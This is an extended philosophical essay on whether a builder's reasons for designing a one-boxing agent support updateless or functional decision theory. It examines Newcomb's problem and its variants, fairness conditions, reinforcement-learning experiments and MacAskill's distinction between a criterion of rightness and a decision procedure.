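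An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has one node each for the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism node for each of these, which determines how that node depends on its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. An arrow runs from D̃ to D because the rule produces the decision. Another runs from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction because the predictor responds to the agent's rule. When the agent makes only one decision, its decision rule is the same as its policy.

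Followers of CDT calculate

E[U | do(D = d), observations]

Here the arrow that they cut is the one from the rule to the decision, and two-boxing wins as before. What MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT uses a different calculation:

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Setting the rule changes everything downstream of it, including the prediction, so one-boxing wins. The formula also no longer conditions on observations. This matters in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent that has already conditioned on box B being full can't make that more likely by choosing a different rule. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary, because an agent that chooses a rule but still conditions on what it has seen will usually behave as before.

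Updateless CDT therefore gives the builder's answer in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but not in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the physical graph of that problem, a shared source code S has arrows to the agent's rule and to its twin's rule, but there are no arrows between the two rules. Changing the agent's rule doesn't change the twin's, so an agent that follows updateless CDT defects. A builder who writes the source code before anyone copies it does better because she intervenes on S, which affects both rules.

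An FDT agent uses a different graph. Intervening on its rule means supposing that its source code compiles differently everywhere, so the graph has an arrow from its rule to its twin's, and the agent cooperates. On this account, FDT differs from CDT both in selecting rules without conditioning on observations and in using a logical rather than physical notion of causation. Someone could accept the first change and reject the second.

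The early-prediction case has the same graph as the twins case, with the builder's habits of thought in place of S and the predictor in place of the twin. So an agent that follows updateless CDT should take both boxes from an early predictor, even though MacDermott and colleagues list it as a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem. Their graph includes an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor, and an early prediction removes that arrow.

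Greene finds a similar difficulty in the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which ranks policies by the credences an agent would have before any evidence. Suppose the prediction happens at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence cannot tell whether that moment has passed, and the best policy depends on whether it has. With a nearly perfect predictor, two-boxing is the better policy if the probability that noon is still to come is below about 0.001, the same threshold as for the builder. The builder has evidence about the date, but this agent has none, and Greene doubts that its probability has any definite value. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem because it relies on logical dependence and ignores time.

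MacDermott and colleagues explain how someone could learn what she needs to know to apply each theory. To apply CDT, she could randomly assign acts to agents similar to herself, in a way the predictor can't foresee, and record the results. To apply updateless CDT, she would assign decision rules instead. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for FDT, because nobody has a formal theory of how to discover logical causation from observation. A builder could run the second experiment by building agents with various rules and letting the predictor examine them. If the predictor has already acted, though, random assignment breaks the link between his prediction and the agents' code, and two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead. UDT's supporters would answer that the experiment has removed the correlation they care about.

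### Predictions made before the agent was born

In Meacham's example, the predictor acts before the agent is born. He uses the example to argue against the suggestion that CDT agents do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. Being able to bind itself doesn't help a CDT agent here, because no commitment it makes can affect the prediction. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an EDT agent takes one box and gets $1 million.

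In a footnote, Meacham considers whether someone could construct a similar case against EDT. An EDT agent born knowing what is in both boxes will take both, even if it can bind itself, and will usually end up poor. Meacham denies that this counts against EDT, because the agent never expects to get rich by one-boxing. A critic might compare the two policies by their objective chances of success. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know those chances, the critic is exploiting its ignorance, and if it does know them, its credences conflict with what it knows.

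This reply works if we judge the agent by its own expectations. But a builder who writes the code before the boxes are filled has different expectations. She wants a one-boxer even if it will know from the start what the boxes hold, although an EDT agent with that knowledge would never have reason to agree with her. She can therefore give the agent advice that it could not have given itself at any earlier time.

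Greene replies to cases like Meacham's by asking what they test. He thinks of decision theorists as running imaginary experiments in which they vary one thing and see how much value results. They stipulate that the agents' beliefs match the real chances and that the agents have unlimited time to think, so that neither error nor slowness affects the outcome. Two-boxing does better if the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, but theories that recommend one-boxing do better if she varies the agent's theory and lets the predictor respond. Greene traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to this choice of what to vary, and believes that someone who thinks causally can choose either.

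An experiment that compares decision theories has to begin when an agent can adopt one. If the prediction came before the agent was born, the agent's theory cannot affect it, so varying the theory will not bring in a million dollars. To change the prediction, the experimenter would have to vary whatever produced the agent. Greene says that the experimenter would then be studying an "agent generator", which may be fascinating, but would not learn from this whether the resulting agents choose rationally.

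He treats a well-known medical case similarly. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that a certain condition causes both smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition, so if she gives up smoking, she loses the pleasure and gains nothing. For a builder who accepts CDT, an early prediction is like Susan's condition because it already exists and the builder's code won't change it.

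A builder is an agent generator, but in the standard case she makes a difference by choosing the agent's theory, which is what Greene wants an experimenter to vary. Greene's reply therefore doesn't defeat the builder's argument in that case. When the agent is born matters only as a sign of whether its theory could have affected the prediction. If a builder finishes the code on Monday, the predictor reads it on Tuesday, and the agent first runs on Wednesday, then the theory in the code caused the prediction even though the agent had not yet run. This case tests the theory. In Meacham's case, by contrast, no version of the agent existed for anyone to examine.

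The reply also limits what the builder's argument can support. If success counts only when the agent's theory causes it, a one-boxer's million doesn't count when the predictor acted before the agent existed. UDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in that case, so someone who accepts Greene's restriction needs a separate reason to agree with them.

Whether the argument presupposes the theory it is meant to support depends on which predictions it covers. It doesn't for predictions that depend causally on the finished code, because a builder who accepts CDT will also write a one-boxer by her own standards. This is why premise 1 can persuade people who initially accept CDT. For earlier predictions, premise 1 no longer applies, and only a builder who already gives weight to non-causal correlations will write a one-boxer, so using her choice to support UDT would be circular.

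A supporter of UDT could avoid the circle by imagining a builder who works before every relevant prediction, regardless of who really built the agent or when. Any such builder, even one who accepts CDT, would build a one-boxer. But this makes the bridge premise harder to accept, because it now implies that an agent should follow the theory an imaginary builder would have given it, even if its real builder wanted the same things, made no mistake by her own standards, and had good causal reasons to give it a different theory.

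Using the real builder also leads to an odd result. If she accepts CDT, she will judge Son of CDT to be the best agent to build, and the bridge premise would make Son of CDT the correct theory of rational choice. It might then be rational for one agent to take a single box and for another with the same beliefs and values, facing the same boxes, to take both, because their builders finished work on different days. Followers of CDT will probably blame the bridge premise for this, while supporters of UDT will blame CDT for giving the builder bad advice.

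### Theories that recommend themselves

A builder who accepts CDT and writes Son of CDT seems to admit that CDT is not the best theory to have. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Skyrms observes that choosing a method for a whole sequence of decision problems, which he calls a world, is itself a decision problem, so a general enough theory applies to that choice. A theory will be self-recommending for some worlds and will recommend adopting a conflicting theory for others.

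Meacham makes this more precise by using the theory to rank all policies from the standpoint of some fixed beliefs and values. The theory is self-recommending from that standpoint if the policies that a follower might actually carry out are among those it ranks highest.

He demands this only for agents who expect to update properly, keep their values and stick to the theory. The last condition is needed for cases like that of an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home, even though the policy of going to the bar and not drinking has a higher value by EDT's own standard. This conflict arises because she doubts her willpower, not because of a flaw in EDT.

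With these conditions in place, CDT still fails to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has yet to act, because it ranks one-boxing policies above the two-boxing policy its followers will carry out. Meacham's own example is Satan's Apple, in which an agent accepts infinitely many offers that are each worth accepting and is expelled from Eden. Once the predictor has acted, however, CDT ranks two-boxing highest and so recommends itself. If he acted before the agent's birth, CDT recommends itself in Newcomb's problem throughout her life, even though she ends up with only $1,000.

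A theory can recommend itself without being sensible. Consider a theory on which an agent should follow whatever policy has the lowest expected utility. By that standard, its own policy is the best one. Self-recommendation is at most one point in a theory's favour, and it is unclear how much a failure to recommend itself should count against a theory. Carlsmith rejects CDT but points out in its defence that it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything if someone pays enough. Someone offered millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio might do well to acquire the belief, even though it would still be false. Carlsmith thinks that arguments from self-modification might have more force if they considered only changes with robust advantages, or only fair problems.

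Policy-level theories do better on this test because their followers carry out the policy the theory ranked highest. Meacham considers his cohesive theories suitably self-recommending, but he warns that his definition assumes a theory that works from an agent's current beliefs, values and options, and one of his versions does not.

Even a policy-level theory cannot recommend itself in every case. If someone fines every agent that follows a particular theory, whatever the agent does, then those agents have reason to adopt another theory that leads to the same acts, to avoid the fine. This problem can arise for any theory that aims at good results, because its followers can't avoid the fine by choosing differently. Greene excludes such cases from his experiments, but he suspects that no single theory does best in all the remaining problems.

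## How the best design depends on the problems it will face

If Greene is right that no single theory does best in every problem, a builder needs some idea of which problems her agent will meet. Usually she has to guess. Suppose she expects it to meet one problem, and w(j) is her probability that it will be problem j. She then scores each policy by

V(π) = Σ w(j) × V(π, j)

Here V(π, j) is the expected value of policy π in problem j, calculated as before, and the sum is over all the problems she thinks possible. Changing the weights can change which agent is best to build, even if the problems stay the same.

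Anyone who tests agents on a set of problems also has to decide how much each problem counts. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate an agent and respond to what it would do in circumstances it may never meet. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many of these environments, and they propose to measure this ability by testing agents on a set of them. The same agents might rank differently on a different set.

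The builder who didn't know when the predictor would act could ignore the odds, because an agent that checks the date is best whatever they are. In some mixtures of problems, however, the best design depends on how likely each problem is.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Some philosophers think we should bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers fare differently only in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers do better there. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. As in Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box or both. But here a demon has tried to work out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she concluded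 that the agent would two-box there, and nothing if she concluded it would one-box.

What the agent does in Revenge makes no difference to the demon, so everyone takes both boxes. If the predictions are perfect, the payoffs are:

| Policy in the original problem | Payoff in the original | Payoff in Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxers are $999,000 ahead in the original and $1,000,000 behind in Revenge. If r is the builder's probability that her agent will meet the original, and 1 − r her probability that it will meet Revenge, she should build a one-boxer only if

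r × $999,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000

This requires r to be above 1,000/1,999, or about 50.03%. If the predictors are right 99% of the time, the leads shrink to $979,000 and $980,000, and the threshold is still about 50.03%. A one-boxer that meets each problem once ends up with $1,001,000, while a two-boxer ends up with $1,002,000.

Teaching the agent to tell the two problems apart doesn't help, because the demon in Revenge cares only about what the agent would do in the original. Comparing worst cases doesn't help the builder choose either, since both agents might end up with only $1,000. Schwarz considers the two problems equally far-fetched, and says we can't tell which disposition would serve us better without more information about the world.

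He uses Revenge to argue against the claim that FDT agents generally do better than others, because FDT agents one-box and so lose a million dollars in that problem. The argument works against an agent that one-boxes no matter what. But if the builder gives a UDT agent her own probabilities, and Revenge is more likely than the original Newcomb problem, the agent will calculate that two-boxing in the original is the better policy and do so.

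Premise 1 therefore still holds, because the builder still does best with an agent that follows the ex ante best policy. But that policy doesn't always include one-boxing. If Revenge is the more likely problem, a CDT agent follows the best policy in both problems, and the builder needs other cases to support premise 2.

### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated cases like this. They mention a mind reader who gives an agent $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that it would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They concede that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes an agent in one problem for behaving rationally in another, so they claim only that FDT is superior in fair problems. They informally define a problem as fair if the agent has no false beliefs and "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand".

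By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do with the two boxes in that problem, whereas Revenge is unfair because the demon responds to what the agent would do with two other boxes.

Greene instead requires that the conditions for reward and punishment "do not essentially reference the decision-making theory that the agent employs". A demon who kills followers of CDT violates this requirement. Greene thinks these deaths no more count against CDT than the poisoning of patients counts against the flu treatment they were taking. Newcomb's predictor and the demon in Revenge both satisfy the requirement, because the first rewards predicted one-boxing and the second rewards predicted two-boxing, whatever theory leads to the choice. In Revenge, someone who two-boxes from habit gets the million just as a follower of CDT does. Revenge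 is therefore a proper test by Greene's standard, and it supports his suspicion that no theory does best on every such test.

Yudkowsky and Soares's condition excludes Revenge only if the original problem counts as a separate dilemma. But someone could combine the two by having Omega toss a fair coin and give the agent the original problem on heads and Revenge on tails. In both cases, Omega fills the opaque box according to a perfect prediction of what she would do on heads. Her payoff now depends only on her behaviour within a single problem, so the combined problem looks fair. Before the toss, a policy of two-boxing on heads is worth $500 more than one-boxing on heads.

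Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, because what the agent gets on heads depends on what she would do on tails. If heads and tails are separate dilemmas, Omega is rewarding her in one dilemma for her behaviour in another, and counterfactual mugging is as unfair as Revenge. If they are parts of one dilemma, counterfactual mugging is fair, but so is the combination of Newcomb's problem and Revenge.

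The wording of the condition has also varied. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz quotes a version that refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". This phrase makes it clearer that Omega may respond to what the agent would have done, but it doesn't settle where one dilemma ends and another begins.

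A stricter condition might require that what an agent gets in one situation never depend on what she would do in a different one. This would exclude Revenge, even in the combined version, but also counterfactual mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent may find box B empty because of what she would have done on finding it full. Of the five problems compared earlier, those two are the only ones in which the updateless agent did better than both the CDT agent and the EDT agent, and in the other three it tied with the better of them. Without those two cases, the builder could do equally well with an agent that followed CDT on some occasions and EDT on others. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this kind of switching as a reason to doubt both theories.

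Policy-level theorists can avoid this by counting the combined problem as fair and accepting that the best policy for it is to two-box on heads, which UDT allows. They would then have to give up the general claim that one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem, and say instead that it is rational for agents who don't give too much weight to Revenge.

Schwarz has a more basic objection to the condition. Followers of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Followers of EDT can say that what matters is evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. He concludes that FDT comes out ahead only if the condition is read in a special way tailored to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how hard fairness is to define with a game that punishes anyone who acts like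 a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, although the rule is stated only in terms of acts. They think it would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with the result of a CDT agent who has to act differently from its own copy, but they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every unfair problem.

A builder choosing a design has no reason to care whether the problems it will face are fair. Schwarz points out that if someone is going to punish FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one. She should consider unfair problems if they are likely, and she can ignore fair ones that will never come up. The fairness condition matters only for the bridge premise, which someone could restrict to the agent it would be best to build if all problems were fair. But that agent may not be the best one for any real builder.

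### Social life and richer preferences

A reader of Schwarz's post about Revenge replied that we play Newcomb-like games all the time. People decide whether to trust us with money, secrets or power by judging our character, and they more often trust someone who will predictably pass up some money. The reader thought that demons who reward us for being untrustworthy elsewhere are much rarer. If so, r is well above 50.03%, and the builder should write a one-boxer.

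Research on AI gives some support to the first half of this reply. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) expect such situations to be common when AI systems deal with people or with each other. One of their examples is a self-driving car that always drives carefully. Once other drivers know this, they cut it off more often, so how well the car does depends on its policy as well as on what it does on a particular day. Bell and colleagues also think most real situations are only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does rather than to its policy.

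These situations also vary, since the car might do better with a reputation for being less considerate, while the trustworthy person does better with a reputation for being more considerate. So if Newcomb-like problems are common, the builder has a reason to consider how others will respond to her agent's policy, but she can't conclude from their frequency alone which policy to choose.

Schwarz agrees that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But real people also care about each other, about their integrity and reputation, and about punishing those who make unfair offers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests that a builder could use such concerns. He imagines an agent called Twinky, under arrest with her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses,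 she goes free and the other gets ten.

A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses, and so does her clone. If Twinky instead cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years when Twinky stays silent and ten when she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse and may be much better, so a caring follower of CDT can stay silent without any special theory about twins. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it would practically never face that problem.

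This is good advice for some builders, but it has drawbacks. A proud agent will also refuse to pay a blackmailer who would have made the threat regardless, so it suffers without having deterred anyone. An updateless agent can take into account whether the blackmailer was responding to a prediction. The builder's argument also assumed that she and the agent want the same things. If she changes what the agent wants, she still has to judge it by her own preferences, and it may do something she dislikes in a problem she hadn't considered.

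An agent's design can also affect which problems it meets. A blackmailer who recognises an agent that won't pay will usually leave it alone. Schwarz accepts that this often makes selfish FDT agents do better than selfish CDT agents, on average across a population. But he thinks a somewhat better test of a decision theory would compare results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. On that test, an agent that has already been threatened does better by paying, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He says he can't prove that his test is the better one. A builder would use the population average, because she benefits when her agent's design deters blackmailers from making threats.

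### One policy, many theories

The caring Twinky and a selfish Twinky who follows FDT both stay silent, so in that problem a builder who looks only at behaviour has no reason to prefer one to the other. More generally, many different programs can produce the same policy, and her calculation gives them all the same value, because V(π) depends on what the agent would do in response to each observation.

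The transparent Newcomb problem has only four policies, if we leave out randomising. Every decision theory that gives definite advice there leads to one of the four, so the builder can sort theories into at most four groups by their results, but she can't rank the theories within a group.

One program in the winning group might be a lookup table with two entries: "if box B is full, take it alone" and "if box B is empty, take both boxes". With a 99% accurate predictor, its expected payoff is $990,010, the same as for an agent that reaches the same policy through UDT. The table contains no theory of probability, causation or rational choice. A silly rule can also do well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", under which agents choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. In the original Newcomb's problem, if the options are labelled "one-box" and "two-box", these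 agents take one box and do as well as anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the alphabetical rule does badly in most other problems. But a longer table would not do badly if it listed the best response to every observation the agent might make. A builder would still prefer a short program that works out the right responses, because it is easier to write and check. These are engineering reasons, and anyone who uses them to support UDT as a theory of rational choice has to add that a simple, general description of the best policy also explains why its acts are rational. The builder's calculation doesn't show this.

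The lookup table also makes it harder to say what the bridge premise means. The premise refers to the theory that the best agent would follow, but the table doesn't reason from a theory. If following a theory only requires acting in accordance with it, the table follows every theory that recommends the same acts, including CDT combined with suitably altered preferences. The premise then needs some further way to choose among them.

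### Agents shaped by their environment

A builder could train agents on Newcomb-like problems, or let the most successful agents reproduce, instead of calculating which agent is best. The results depend heavily on what the process rewards.

Bell and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward. Their agents are value-based, which means that they estimate how much reward each act brings and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, including any randomising. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the expected rewards are:

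- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which gives 10. But whatever p is, the agent finds that two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing, so it learns to two-box more often. The box is then full less often, and the average reward falls towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate, and it increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate, then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if each act it takes is among the best available given that the agent has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. An agent that stopped experimenting early might remain a one-boxer, but only because it never found out that two-boxing would bring 5 more.

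An environment that rewards one-boxers twice as much can therefore still produce two-boxers. The learner compares acts, as a follower of CDT does, while the builder compares policies. Bell and colleagues contrast their agents with agents in earlier studies, which assigned values to whole policies and ended up with the best one they considered.

Bell and colleagues also simulated other games. In one, Death goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent does. The agent gets 10 for avoiding him, 5 for meeting him in Aleppo, and nothing for meeting him in Damascus. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each setting, the agents reliably found this policy if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win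 only 1, the agents kept switching between moves and apparently never settled, though the researchers couldn't prove this. They studied only simple learners, mostly in problems with a single repeated choice.

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learning agents facing Newcomb's problem learned to choose whatever maximised expected utility, which the paper contrasts with approaches based on CDT. The results probably differ because the experiments used different kinds of predictor. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem the predictor predicts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way he fails to foresee. One-boxing then brings more reward on average, and an ordinary learner will discover this.

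*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and describes a working agent for simple repeated choices and Newcomb-like problems. The agent judges each policy by the lowest expected reward compatible with its uncertainty, so it doesn't need a single probability for every possibility. This goal differs from the builder's and can favour a different design. Suppose the builder has no idea whether her agent will meet Newcomb's problem or Revenge, and that in each the predictor matches the agent's probabilities, as in Bell and colleagues' version. An agent that one-boxes in the original with a probability of about 50.03% can expect about $500,750 in either problem, while a pure one-boxer or two-boxer is guaranteed only $1,000. But once she has a definite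 value for r, one of the pure policies is at least as good on average as any mixture.

Evolution raises a similar issue. The 2020 paper that recommended FDT until someone finds a more successful theory also reports that FDT did well in direct competition with other theories in an evolutionary environment. What such a contest can show depends on which agents meet each other. In the dilemma described earlier, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If agents meet a copy of themselves with probability c and otherwise meet a random member of the population, an agent that always cooperates gets 1 more than one that always defects when each meets its copy, and 1 less when each meets a random partner. Its average advantage is c − (1 − c), so cooperators spread only if c is greater than one half. An agent that can recognise its copies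 and cooperates only with them has an advantage over defectors whenever c is above zero.

The programmer of an evolutionary simulation can make either cooperators or defectors win by choosing the value of c, the payoffs and how well the agents recognise one another. These factors had particular values in real evolution, and Schwarz accepts that our ancestors probably faced many problems like blackmail and the twins' dilemma. But evolution could have produced much the same behaviour by giving them pride and concern for others, so he doesn't conclude that it made them followers of FDT.

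## Building a good agent and choosing well as two questions

The main objection to the bridge premise is that a builder can have good reasons to produce an agent that chooses badly, just as evolution could have favoured proud people whether or not their choices were rational. Writing an agent's code and taking boxes are separate acts that happen at different times and affect different things, so someone who judges both by CDT can approve of building a one-boxer and still think the one-boxer chooses irrationally.

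With the 99% predictor from the earlier calculations, the two judgements look like this:

| Act | What it can affect | Values under CDT | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code before the prediction | the prediction, the contents of box B, and what the agent takes | one-boxer $990,000, two-boxer $11,000 | write a one-boxer |
| Choosing after the prediction | only what the agent takes | two-boxing is worth $1,000 more | take both boxes |

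A follower of CDT applies the same rule in both rows, comparing what each available act would cause. She accepts premises 1 and 2 of the builder's argument and rejects only premise 3.

The builder and the agent may also be the same person. Suppose someone trains herself on Sunday to take one box, a predictor studies her on Monday, and she faces the boxes on Tuesday. By the standard of CDT, her training was rational, but taking one box on Tuesday is irrational if she can still take both. If the training left her unable to take both, she makes no choice on Tuesday that could be assessed.

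### Why two-boxers accept being poorer

Defenders of CDT have long had to explain why two-boxers end up without the million. Gibbard and Harper discussed this problem in the paper that contains the taunt about why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. David Lewis answered the taunt in a 1981 article that used it as a title, and Joyce answered it again in his 1999 book on the foundations of CDT.

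Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the predictor rewards people he expects to one-box, and that one-boxing is irrational. Some readers take them to be complaining that he rewards irrationality, but that complaint would be false, because he would still fill the same boxes for the same people if one-boxing turned out to be rational. A defender of CDT therefore can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as rigged against rational people. Greene advises her to accept that rational agents end up worse off in it.

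In Joyce's version of the problem, the psychologist made his deposit on Friday and offers a thousand-dollar bill on Monday. Someone who takes the bill may well wish she were the kind of person who refuses it, because the psychologist would then have deposited a million dollars. But she is wishing for a larger bank balance on Monday morning, and even with that balance she would be $1,000 better off taking the bill. Her wish therefore doesn't commit her to thinking that refusing it is wise.

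A builder can do more than wish. If she finishes before Friday, she decides what kind of agent the psychologist will find.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the objection in terms that moral philosophers use. A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice right or rational, and a decision procedure is how an agent makes her choices. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will usually lose. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

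MacAskill's main parallel is with utilitarianism. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. She may still decide that she will do more good by almost never lying and by being kind to her friends than by calculating the effects of everything she does. Learning that utilitarianism is true might even lead some people to do less good, because others would notice that they treat people as means to an end. And someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could in principle always act rightly by its standard.

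People use "CDT" for both a criterion of rational choice, R_CDT, and a decision procedure, P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim that a choice is rational only if no available alternative can be expected to cause better results. P_CDT is a procedure that outputs only choices that R_CDT counts as rational. Academic philosophers who defend CDT are usually defending R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety often have P_CDT in mind. R_UDT is the claim that a choice is rational only if it belongs to the policy that is best by the agent's prior probabilities, and P_UDT is the corresponding procedure.

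In this notation, premises 1 and 2 imply that a builder who believes R_CDT should sometimes install a procedure other than P_CDT. The bridge premise is the step from "P_UDT is the best procedure to install" to "R_UDT is true". Those who believe R_CDT deny that the second claim follows from the first, just as a utilitarian denies that honesty must be the criterion of rightness if honest people do the most good.

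R_UDT is still a possible criterion. MacAskill distinguishes theories that assess acts directly from theories that assess something else first and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism is of the second kind. Hooker judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. Someone who accepts R_UDT likewise judges policies by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best policy.

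Defenders of the bridge premise, as well as its critics, can use the contrast between acts and procedures. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that first separate the evaluation of actions from the evaluation of deliberative procedures. These arguments then defend acting in line with a beneficial procedure, even when it leads the agent to choose against her preferences. Still, the contrast shows that this second step needs an argument.

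### Assessing everything by the same standard

MacAskill thinks that a believer in CDT can keep much of what attracts people to FDT. On the view he calls Global CDT, we assess acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator could have better effects if people choose their partners by reputation, or can tell what someone is like without seeing how she plays.

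Some writers call such cases "rational irrationality", but MacAskill finds the phrase misleading because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He would say that the cooperator's act is irrational but comes from a rational disposition.

This is a drawback, since nobody can have the cooperative disposition, act on it, and also defect. The two verdicts can't be combined into one piece of advice for a person's whole life. A defender of Global CDT can reply that advice is always for a particular decision. Someone deciding what sort of person to become, like the builder, needs the verdict on dispositions, while someone deciding what to do in the next minute, like the agent she builds, needs the verdict on acts.

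### Hoping for an agent and building one

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT mainly because, they say, its followers get more utility. MacAskill finds that they measure this in several ways. Sometimes they seem to mean the utility an agent would get over her life by following the theory, and sometimes the average she would get by facing one dilemma repeatedly. In places they count what she would get in other possible worlds. MacAskill thinks the lifetime measure is the most common, and on that measure they are comparing decision procedures. Since philosophers propose CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts, he finds it odd to treat the three theories as rivals.

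He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked which theory a parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows. MacAskill answers that he would hope his daughter follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and CDT if he knew she didn't have the gene. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she follows any other theory.

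In a case like Susan's, where one condition causes both smoking and cancer, a father who heard that his daughter doesn't smoke would have good news about her genes. But a builder who installs EDT doesn't change anyone's genes, so the example works for deciding what to hope for but not what to build. Yudkowsky and Soares invited this confusion by asking what would be good news. The builder's argument relies on what the code causes, so it works better without the daughter example.

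In the comments under MacAskill's essay, Demski agrees that the FDT paper is vague about its measure and says this was partly deliberate, as "FDT" was meant to cover a family of theories. UDT's standard, expected value by the agent's own prior probabilities, is more definite. MacAskill had objected that this standard gives silly results. His example is someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He says avocado is the better choice by her prior.

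Demski answers that the prior ranks policies, and a policy can make her choice depend on what she finds out. Suppose her prior gave a 60% chance that she would prefer avocado, and she gets 1 for a sandwich she prefers and 0 for the other. Always choosing avocado is worth 0.6, and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1. So UDT gives the common-sense answer about sandwiches. It differs from theories that update on observations, but only in cases like the transparent Newcomb problem.

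This answers the complaint about vagueness. It doesn't show that the prior is the right standpoint for judging, and MacAskill raises a similar objection to the claim that FDT does best in the standard cases. Followers of CDT say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem. The parties disagree about how to understand "expected utility", so none of them can settle the matter by saying that their own theory maximizes it.

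### How far the parallel with ethics goes

Chess players and utilitarians need rules of thumb partly because they can't calculate everything. A chess player with unlimited computing power could search every line of play to the end and wouldn't need advice about her queen. An agent that runs P_CDT with unlimited computing power still gets only about $1,000 from a reliable predictor. Better calculation therefore closes the gap between criterion and procedure in chess but not in Newcomb's problem.

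The closer parallel is with a utilitarian whose friends can tell how she makes decisions. However well she calculates, they may trust her less because they know she would betray them whenever she concluded that doing so would produce more good. Here too, the procedure has bad results because of how other people respond to it. Many moral philosophers accept that utilitarianism might require its followers to stop thinking like utilitarians, and they do not regard this as a refutation.

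Supporters of policy-level theories can reply that decision theory differs from ethics. A moral theory might be true even if believing it made the world worse, because nobody proposes it merely as a means to something else. Decision theory is about choosing effective means to whatever one wants. If people who follow a decision theory predictably get less of what they want, this seems to count against the theory, as it wouldn't with a moral theory. A causal decision theorist will answer that her theory does identify the most effective act available, and that no act could make better options available once the boxes are full or empty. The supporters' reply gives some reason to think that failing to recommend itself is worse for a decision theory than for a moral theory, but it depends on whether one measures effectiveness by acts or by whole procedures.

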